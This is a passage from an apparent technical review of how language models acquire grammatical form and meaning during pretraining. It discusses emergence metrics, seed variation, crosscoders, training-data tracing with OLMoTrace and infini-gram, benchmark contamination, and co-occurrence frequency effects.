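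Their argument is easiest to follow with an answer ten tokens long, which counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Probability of each token | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

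The model gets steadily better at predicting each token, but its exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Liu and colleagues score all 91 tasks by exact match, so this may affect their dates for when models learn each task, especially tasks with longer answers. Scivetti and colleagues' measure also turns a continuous quantity into right or wrong. Plotting the average of D with the phrase minus D with "or" would show whether the models were improving gradually before their accuracy changed.

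Better scoring doesn't remove every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of exam questions and found that scores began to improve only after the model's average surprisal on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including a form of arithmetic, that still show jumps with continuous measures.

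Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sharp changes within individual Pythia runs. In one task, the model reads a series of numbers, then the start of the same series again, and has to continue it. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so in a case like this the learning can be dated to within 1,000 steps.

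But Baherwani and colleagues mostly used a single prompt per task, because the date varied slightly between prompts. A test such as the rock test averages over thousands of items, so if a model learns each item suddenly but at different times, the average will still rise gradually. A date for a whole skill will therefore be less precise than a date for one prompt.

### Variation between random seeds

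A random seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training text. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. On the repetition task, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to answer correctly, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned.

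Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the random seed can even determine whether a model learns a grammatical rule. They trained small models to turn statements into questions. Turning "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question requires moving "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The training questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training text contained hints about which was right.

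Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models for each mixture of text. When 90% of the hints favoured the correct rule, most of the six-layer models applied it to every test sentence, but some applied the wrong rule to every one. The models still fell into separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured surprisal instead of accuracy, so the split doesn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Averaging over the seeds would make it look as if the models had half-learned the rule, when hardly any of them had.

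Broader measures vary less. EleutherAI compared 50 Pythia runs, ten for each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues used. The runs went through similar phases of learning, and only two had clearly unusual final scores. But models of the same size often disagreed on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Accuracy also fell late in training for most of the smaller sizes. Because an emergence point marks the first success, it doesn't show whether the model later partly loses the skill.

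In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) provide some indirect support for the idea that form comes first. They measured how much the predictions of models with different seeds diverged during training. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on function words such as "the" and "of" than on content words such as nouns and verbs. Function words mark much of the grammatical structure of English sentences. But they are also very common, and the models agreed sooner on common words in general.

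Scivetti and colleagues inferred the order of learning from one run each of three models, which they chose because those models had the best final scores on meaning. The uneven scores across sizes, such as the drop from 71.3% for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model to 56.9% for the 1.4-billion-weight one, may also be partly due to the random seed. EleutherAI's repeated runs can't settle this, because they include no model larger than 410 million weights, and the standard Pythia model of that size scored 52.0% on meaning. Settling it would require retraining a model that does learn the meaning. The smallest model that scored above 90% is the 400-million-weight Ettin model, and a few more runs of it would show how much the gap between form and meaning varies with the seed.

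## What changes inside the network as training proceeds

For part of its training, Pythia-12b handled the grammar of "let alone" but scored at chance on what the phrase implies. The scores don't show whether the model was changing internally during that time in ways that later helped with the meaning. To find out, researchers compare internal states across checkpoints. They have measured when the vectors of individual words stop changing, trained probes to identify who did what to whom, and split the internal states into features they can follow through training.

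### When word vectors stop moving

To date semantics, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues use the cosine similarity between a word's vector at a checkpoint, $v_t$, and in the final model, $v_T$. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(v_t, v_T) = \frac{v_t \cdot v_T}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_T\|}$$

They also wrote 32 pairs of right and wrong word forms, such as "I am" and "I are", and tracked the probability the model gave each form. By the end of training, Pythia and OLMo 3 gave the right form about 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

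| Change | Pythia | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model begins to favour the right forms | by about 100 million tokens | before the first trained checkpoint |
| This preference levels off | 1 to 10 billion | 10 to 100 billion |
| Word vectors begin to turn towards their final direction | well after 1 billion | no date given |
| Word vectors level off | after 100 billion | about 2 trillion |

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models acquire morphology (the forms of words) before semantics. However, the first two rows measure the model's predictions, and the last two measure its vectors for the same words. The table shows that Pythia favours "I am" over "I are" long before the vector for "am" settles. A model can evidently use a word correctly before the word's vector settles, so there is no reason to assume that the vector must settle before the model learns what the word means.

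A word's vector can also change a lot while the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose that at one checkpoint the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.8. Later in training, the whole space has rotated by 90 degrees, so "cat" is (0, 1) and "dog" is (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is still 0.8, and if the layers that use these vectors have rotated with them, the model's predictions are unchanged. But each word's similarity to its own earlier vector is now 0. If meaning lies in the relations between concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, the model already had the relation between "cat" and "dog" before the rotation, but someone using the drift measure would date it to the end of the rotation.

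Vectors can settle without acquiring any meaning. A curve showing each checkpoint's similarity to the final one has to end at 1, whatever the model has learned, because the last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. The vectors of a model trained on shuffled words would presumably also approach their final direction.

One reason is that developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, towards the end of training. For example, Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, took the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model's vectors for words in 358 example sentences from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They described the shape of the whole cloud of vectors by which points cluster together at which distances. This description stays the same when the cloud turns, so it avoids the problem with "cat" and "dog".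 The shape varied while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate fell steadily to zero in the last stage of training.

During the much longer first stage, when the model did most of its learning, the shape moved away from that of the untrained model only inconsistently. Ashoff and Rodu compared the checkpoints with other states of the same model and with an artificial cloud in which all words are equally far apart. Neither comparison tests for meaning, because a model that grouped words by spelling would also differ from both. They could test for meaning by comparing each checkpoint with WordNet's groups of synonyms.

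### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words but assign them different semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. A model that represents these roles captures at least part of what the sentences mean. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked whether models learn semantic roles from predicting text or only from later training to identify them.

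They trained four small models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The test gives the model a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and the answer is a stretch of the sentence. A linear layer on top of the model scores each token as the possible start or end of the answer. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one. If the right answer to another question is "a long walk" and the model picks "long walk in", it gets two of the three words right and adds a wrong one, for an F1 of 67%.

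Griffiths and Musolesi compared three versions of each model. In the frozen version, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the answer layer and the word vectors. The untrained version is the same except that the fixed layers have random weights. In the fine-tuned version, they trained everything on the task. From the scores they compute the share of the achievable gain that comes from pretraining:

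$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

The sizes in the table leave out the word vectors, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

| | 0.4 million weights | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 24.2% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 26.1% |
| Frozen pretrained layers | 36.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
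| Fine-tuned | 44.6% | 53.3% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| E | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Pretraining adds 12 points in the smallest model and almost 19 in the largest. E still falls as models get larger because they gain even more from fine-tuning, so its fall doesn't mean that larger models learn less about roles from text.

In the frozen version, the word vectors still adapt to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because the separator between question and sentence was new to the models in that position. Word vectors alone don't show who bit whom, but adapting them may help the model make better use of its fixed layers. In a stricter test, the researchers trained only the separator's vector and the answer layer. Pretraining still made a statistically significant difference in the two larger models.

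Probes run on each layer before any training on the task scored between 10% and 26%. These scores are hard to interpret without a score for untrained layers on the same probes, especially because untrained layers reached about 25% in the main test.

These results are good evidence that predicting text teaches a model something that helps to identify roles. They don't show when the model learns it, because the study tests only models that have finished pretraining. The checkpoints it compares come from fine-tuning, and they show that the deepest layers change most when a model learns the task. To find out when the learning happens during pretraining, a researcher could run the frozen test on Pythia's pretraining checkpoints, with the untrained checkpoint as the baseline.

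It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects information about roles. In English the doer usually comes before the verb, so the answer layer could get most of what it needs from a good record of word order. The same worry led Jin and Rinard to change the rules of their robot world. A partial check would be to train the answer layer only on active sentences and test it on passives such as "The child was bitten by the dog", where the doer comes after the verb.

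The study also shows that a correlation inside the network can be weak evidence of what the network needs. Griffiths and Musolesi identified individual units that responded selectively to the doer of an action, set their weights to zero and then fine-tuned the models. In the two smaller models, the score on questions about the doer fell by 2 to 3 points. In the largest, it rose from 9.6% to 24.0%. Each of these results comes from a single run, but the drop in score also shrank as model size increased in GPT-2 and Pythia models, for which they used five seeds. Because they fine-tuned the models after removing the units, the experiment tests whether the units help a model learn the task, not whether the pretrained model used them to predict text.

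### Following features through training

A single number in an internal state rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers try to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that ideally stands for one thing, such as "plural noun". If researchers built a separate dictionary for every checkpoint, they would have no simple way to match features from one checkpoint to the next.

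A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It processes the same text through all of them and gives each feature a single strength, $f_i$, for each token. The feature has its own direction, $d_i^c$, at every checkpoint c. The crosscoder adds up the features to rebuild the internal state $x_c$ as $\hat{x}_c$, and training minimises

$$L = \sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i \,\|d_i^c\|$$

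The first term is the error in the rebuilt states. The second is a penalty on the features used, so that the crosscoder explains each token with as few features as possible. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between the two.

Here is an invented case with two checkpoints, two features and states of only two numbers.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | (2.0, 0.1) | (1.9, 3.0) |
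| Direction of feature A (strength 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of feature B (strength 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Rebuilt state | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty | 2 | 5 |

The total loss is 7.02. If feature B had the direction (0, 0.5) at the early checkpoint, the rebuilt state there would be (2, 1.5), and the loss would rise to 10.47. Training therefore shrinks the length of a feature's direction to nearly zero at any checkpoint where the feature is absent, so comparing the lengths across checkpoints shows when the feature appeared.

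In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. This timing is approximate because the neighbouring public checkpoints are at 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Once formed, most features lasted for the majority of the checkpoints.

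Around the same step, most features also rotated to nearly right angles from their old directions, which makes the example in which "cat" and "dog" turn together plausible. A measure based on similarity to the final model will show very little before such a turn, even for a feature that the crosscoder detects both before and after it.

Before step 1,000, the models were mostly learning how often words and pairs of words occur. Their surprisal fell close to the lowest value possible from those frequencies alone. A model can choose "I am" over "I are" using only the frequency of two-word sequences, so Pythia's early success on morphology may mean that the first 100 million tokens taught it which strings are common and nothing yet about grammar.

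Ge and colleagues also tested whether more complex features form later. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, based on the passages that activated them most, on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The scale also mixes form and meaning, since sentence structures get a 3 and "high-level semantic structure" gets a 4.

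The order is clearer for features whose function is known. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work, which found that the second ability builds on the first, but neither ability requires the model to have learned meaning.

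Pythia's scores on the reversed entailment test and on EleutherAI's probes for grammar and sentiment also began to improve at around this time. Because grammar improves then too, and all these models were trained on the same collection of text, the shared timing may reflect a general reorganisation in Pythia that makes many kinds of learning possible, rather than the point at which the model starts to learn meaning.

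### How much of the internal state matters

The length of a feature's direction shows that the feature is present, but not that the model uses it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) found that much of what is present in a model's internal states has little effect on its predictions. They took eight checkpoints from each of seven models, including three Pythia models and one OLMo model, and used four standard methods to split the internal states into components. They then learned a mask that gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, and put the masked state back into the model to see what it predicted.

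Some masks were trained to preserve the internal state and others to preserve the model's predictions, both with a penalty for keeping too much. The table gives median results on new text. An error of 0 means the masked state is identical to the original, and an error of 1 is what one would get by replacing every state with the average state.

| The mask was trained to preserve | Weight kept | Error in the internal state | Change in predictions, as a share of surprisal | Accuracy lost |
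|---|---|---|---|---|
| the internal state | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| the predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

The second kind of mask destroys almost all of the variation in the internal state, yet the model predicts nearly as well as before. For small changes, Bernas and colleagues explain this with the formula

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{\lambda}\,R$$

Q is the approximate change in the predictions, R is the average squared error in the internal state, and λ̄ is how sensitive the predictions are to errors in that direction. An average squared error of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.05, while an average squared error of 1 with a sensitivity of 1 changes them by 0.5.

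Cosine similarity and the first term of the crosscoder's loss do not account for how much each direction affects the model's predictions. A word's vector could drift over 100 billion tokens of training mostly in directions that hardly affect those predictions, and a crosscoder could use many of its features to represent such directions. Bernas and colleagues say that their curves across checkpoints do not give onset dates.

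Their result doesn't show that the discarded 93% is useless, however. They tested one predicted token in each of 3,000 texts and averaged the effects. Removing a direction that mattered only for a rare phrase such as "let alone" could leave that average almost unchanged. To find the directions that matter for a particular skill, a researcher has to measure their effect on a test of that skill.

### Which features affect the answer

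Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They score a model's preference as

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

so a lower score is better. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the amount by which m rises when the feature's strength is set to zero. The relative indirect effect then divides the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints compared:

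$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_k |\text{IE}_k|}$$

The probabilities below are invented. They show what might happen to "are" and "is" when a researcher removes a feature for plural nouns.

| Checkpoint | "are" / "is" with the feature | "are" / "is" without it | Indirect effect | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% | log 2 − log 2 = 0 | 0 |
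| 4 billion | 40% / 10% | 20% / 10% | log 4 − log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 286 billion | 80% / 5% | 40% / 20% | log 16 − log 2 ≈ 2.08 | 0.75 |

The feature has no effect at first, then begins to help, and helps most at the end. The relative figures would be the same if all the effects were a thousand times smaller, so Bayazit and colleagues concentrate on the features with the largest effects. The figures also leave out the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks like one that helps at both. Because removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, and they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee that the effects are causal.

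The Pythia model with 1 billion weights scored near chance (50%) on agreement after 128 million training tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. It learned to handle irregular plurals such as "women" by about 1 billion tokens and sentences with a distracting clause by about 4 billion. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until training ended.

The features kept changing after 4 billion tokens, although a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model had finished learning agreement by then. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", and for the noun "woman". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", with relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", had most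 of its effect at the end (0, 0.18 and 0.82).

The effect of the later changes is less clear. The model may have become more confident in answers it already got right, which accuracy doesn't measure, or it may have replaced many narrow features with a few general ones. Bayazit and colleagues named each feature by reading the passages that activated it most, so the names depend on human judgement.

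The study tested only whether a feature helps the model choose between "is" and "are", which depends on "students" being plural, not on students being people. Although a name such as "plural nouns that describe people" suggests that the model has learned something about meaning, none of the study's indirect effects shows that a feature contributes to how the model handles meaning.

The strongest hint comes from a feature in BLOOM, a multilingual model, that responds to words for a boss or chief in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. "Chief", "jefe" and "chefe" look alike, so a model could partly group them by spelling, but the Hindi word is in a different script. The feature must therefore depend on something other than spelling. It could still depend on form in Bender and Koller's sense, since words for a boss appear in similar contexts in every language. Here too, the study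 measured the feature's effect only on agreement.

The method can be applied beyond grammar because it needs only a test with one right and one wrong continuation, and the rock test for "let alone" already provides "easier" and "harder". A researcher could train a crosscoder on Pythia-12b checkpoints from before and after the score on meaning rose, then look for features that strengthen the preference for "easier" after "let alone" but not after "or". To count as evidence of meaning, such a feature should have the same effect after "much less" and should shift the preference towards "harder" when the adjectives are swapped. If its effect appeared at the same checkpoint as the rise in the score, that would be much better evidence of when the model learned the phrase's meaning than when any vector settled. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for three checkpoints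 of a 1-billion-weight model, so the experiment would take more computing time at 12 billion weights, but far less than training the model again.

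## Tracing behaviour to training text by search and counting

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model changed, but not which text changed it. The most direct way to look for that text is to search the training corpus for the words the model produces. Scanning trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so researchers first build an index.

### Searching trillions of tokens

One such index is a suffix array, a list of all the positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins at each one. Here is the list for a corpus of nine words, "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran":

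| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat and the dog ran |

The suffix array is the middle column. To count "the dog", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with those words, which are rows 8 and 9, so the phrase occurs twice. The program finds these rows much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by looking in the middle of the list, then in the middle of the correct half, and so on. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

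Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built indexes of this kind for four open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, including the Pile. Each index takes up 7 bytes per token. Building one for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine, which could then count how often a phrase of any length occurs in under 20 milliseconds on average.

They also used the index as a simple language model. Given a prompt, it finds the longest ending of the prompt, s, that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and looks at what came next there:

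$$P(w \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "I fed the cat and the dog". The longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the nine-word corpus is "the cat and the dog". It occurs once, before "ran", so "ran" gets a probability of 1. A model that used only the last two words would split the probability equally between "ran" and "saw".

With the Pile as its corpus, the longest-match method correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents that were not in the corpus, compared with 29% for a model limited to the last four tokens. The method was right more than 75% of the time when at least the last 15 tokens matched a passage in the corpus. It was good at completing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

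This method only looks up strings, so nobody would say it understands them, yet it correctly predicts nearly half of all tokens. A language model's average success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that it has learned meaning.

The experiment also shows how much new writing overlaps with old writing. Over 90% of the tokens in the new documents followed a sequence of at least four tokens that also appears in the Pile. For the median token, the matching sequence was six tokens long. Short matches between a text and a corpus are therefore likely whether a person or a model wrote the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches shorter than five words for this reason.

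### From an answer to its possible sources

OLMoTrace applies the same index to a model's answers. Liu and colleagues designed it to work in five steps:

1. Find every maximal span, which is a stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer such stretch. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the spans made up of the rarest tokens, at most one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
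3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. The ranking formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words.

In the first step, a single search of the sorted list finds the longest match from a given starting word. Suppose a model trained on the nine-word corpus writes "the cat and the bird ran". This text isn't in the list, but it would belong just before row 7, "the cat and the dog ran". The row that shares the longest beginning with it must be next to that place, so the search only has to look there to find the match "the cat and the". Starting from the second word gives "cat and the", which can be dropped because it is part of the first match. "Bird" has no match, and "ran" matches by itself, so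 the maximal spans are "the cat and the" and "ran".

In the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens. A span of four common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus gets 10⁻⁸, while a span of three rare tokens that each make up 0.001% gets 10⁻¹⁵. OLMoTrace keeps the shorter span because it is much less likely to be a coincidence. When the developers kept the longest spans instead, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant fell from 64% to 57%.

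For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It took 4.46 seconds on average to find the matching spans and documents for answers of about 458 tokens. With the final settings, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, so more than a third of the documents users see first may have little to do with the answer.

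### What a match can and can't establish

One of the developers' examples shows why a match is hard to interpret. An OLMo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of the solution word for word in the training data. The step was the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have recalled this line, but there are only a few standard ways to write the calculation, so a model that worked it out would probably have written the same line.

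A long match of unusual wording is better evidence of recall, because independent writers rarely produce the same thirty words. It still doesn't identify the source. If the passage occurs in fifty documents, the model may have learned it from any or all of them.

When a search finds no match, the model may still have recalled the text with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that a model gave the exact wording of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 14.3%, and a version one edit away a probability of 14.8%. A search would still find most of the passage after one edit, but several edits could break it into pieces too short to notice.

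*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in computer code. Programmers often copy code and rename its variables, which doesn't change what the code does. If `total = total + price * count` becomes `s = s + price * count`, the longest match shrinks to `+ price * count`, which could come from many different programs.

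Researchers compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, by testing how well each could find the source of a code fragment. They cut the fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the frequent names with random strings. HybridSourceTracker first selects the 100 pieces of code whose vectors are closest to the fragment's, then ranks them by how many short sequences of characters they share with it, wherever these occur. A tool scores 100% if it always ranks the true source first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

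| Length of fragment, in tokens | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 26.1% | 31.4% | 39.2% | 44.3% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 67.3% |
| HybridSourceTracker | 10.5% | 35.0% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In longer fragments, each renamed variable breaks the match, and the remaining pieces occur in many programs.

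The comparison may be slightly unfair to OLMoTrace. HybridSourceTracker's scores match its scores in another test where, according to the paper, only half the fragments had new names, while OLMoTrace's scores are labelled as coming from renamed code. This difference probably explains little of the gap in scores, because HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only 4 points when the chance of replacing each name rose from 10% to 60%.

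Renaming is also a mild change compared with paraphrasing, which can leave no phrase of an English sentence intact. Even a simple paraphrase can escape a search for exact words, as "Bob bought the car from Ann" would if the search were for "Ann sold Bob the car". Gurioli and colleagues left out code that does the same thing in a different way because a model may have generalised it from many similar programs rather than taken it from a single source. This limits what any search can contribute to the debate about meaning, since a model that generalises from thousands of examples and one that loosely rewords a single example could both produce text with no match.

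### Moral reasoning in OLMo 2

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used OLMoTrace to test whether a model reproduces moral judgments from its training text. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model moral dilemmas, asked for its reasoning, an explanation and a decision, and then traced 26,382 of its English responses.

About 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved training text. Of these, 86% were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to be abstracting from varied sources than reproducing memorised judgments.

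The 1% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems because the decision is so short. In a 150-token response, a decision of a single "0" or "1" makes up 0.7% of the text, so it would contain about 1% of the copied tokens even if copying were spread evenly over the response. OLMoTrace also favours rare spans, so it would hardly ever keep a single-digit decision, whether or not the model had recalled it.

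The 3.1% is hard to interpret too. OLMoTrace discards most short or common matches, so the other 97% of the text isn't necessarily new wording. The paper also calls this figure "span density", the term its settings use for the limit on how many spans OLMoTrace keeps. If the figure is the number of spans per 100 tokens, the copied share could be much higher. The lead developer's doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), gives an average span length of about ten tokens, so three spans would cover about 30 tokens in every 100.

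The overlap with the training text was almost identical for right and wrong answers, so copying more text word for word apparently didn't help the model reach the expected judgment. Many of the matches were just phrases from the dilemma, formatting instructions or the standard vocabulary of ethics. The pages retrieved most often included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making and an online debate about utilitarianism.

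The model may still have read the same dilemmas with their verdicts during training. A response usually doesn't repeat the whole dilemma, so tracing the response could miss a page that contains it. To check, a researcher would have to search the training data for the dilemma itself.

### Searching for the questions

Liu did this for 24 widely used tests with infini-gram mini, a slower search tool that covers 83 terabytes of text with a much smaller index. He broke each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, more than a quarter of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were contaminated, as were about a third of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. In over 80% of the contaminated cases there, the correct answer appeared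 along with the question.

By contrast, Liu found no contaminated questions in a sample of 1,000 from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to. A model trained only on the corpora he searched is therefore unlikely to succeed on WinoGrande through exact recall, though the questions could still have appeared in its training data in altered form.

The SWE-bench results are a reason to treat negative findings with caution. Liu found at most one contaminated task out of 500 in any of the corpora, but OpenAI later got three leading models to reproduce repairs or exact details for some of these tasks. Both findings can be true because Liu searched public collections, not those models' own training data. He also searched for the task descriptions, whereas a model could have learned the repair from a copy of the repaired program.

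### Counting how often two names occur together

Counting which words occur together partly avoids the problem of paraphrase. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is governed from Paris" share few phrases, but both contain "Paris" and "France". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used such counts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* to study when a model comes to represent a relation in a simple, linear way.

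They took about 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each one, they tested whether a single linear rule could lead from the model's internal state for the subject, s, to its state just before it gives the answer, o:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

W and b must be the same for every pair in the relation. Suppose each state is two numbers, and the rule doubles the first number, then adds 1 to it. This turns (1, 2) for France into (3, 2), and (2, 1) for Japan into (5, 1). The relation has a linear form if (3, 2) makes the model answer "Paris", (5, 1) makes it answer "Tokyo", and the same rule works for other countries. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation.

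Merullo and colleagues tested the rule by using it to change the subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, they might try to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The causality score is the share of changes that succeed, and they treat a score above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

The researchers counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. For two OLMo models, they counted batch by batch, so they knew how many co-occurrences each of eight checkpoints had trained on. For a third model, GPT-J, they had only the total for the whole corpus. Searching 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 names took about a day on 900 processors.

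| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair above which a relation was consistently linear |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | about 4,000 |

These are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't mean that a model must read a fact 1,000 times to learn it. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

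Across relations and checkpoints, the causality score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and the answer occurred together (0.82) than with the overall frequency of the subject (0.66) or of the answer (0.59). This suggests that models learn from the names appearing together and not just from each name being common.

Frequency also seems to matter more than the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues found that sufficiently frequent relations were very likely to be linear already at their earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. If the training step were decisive, frequent and rare relations should become linear at about the same time. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, a relation whose pairs occur together 50,000 times on average would pass 1,000 co-occurrences after about 40 billion tokens, while one whose pairs average 2,000 would pass that count only halfway through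 the run.

It is less clear how much better frequency predicts the linear form. Within one relation, the count rises with the training step, so the correlation of 0.82 partly reflects how long the model has trained. Predicting the causality score from both the count and the step would help separate their effects.

A model can also complete a relation correctly when that relation has no linear form. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model gave the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing a few examples in the prompt, though each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The causality score was just 44%, so the model must store these facts in some other way. The true number of joint appearances may be higher, since "Boötes" is often written "Bootes", which a search for exact names could miss.

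Merullo and colleagues also reversed the method, estimating from a model's internal states how often a name occurred in its training text. When applied to GPT-J, a predictor trained on OLMo came within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of answers, compared with 42% when it used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Researchers can therefore use the weights alone to estimate how often names occur in an unpublished corpus, but not very reliably. For example, "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on Prince William and 131 when based on Prince Harry.

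### Whether dependence on frequency counts against understanding

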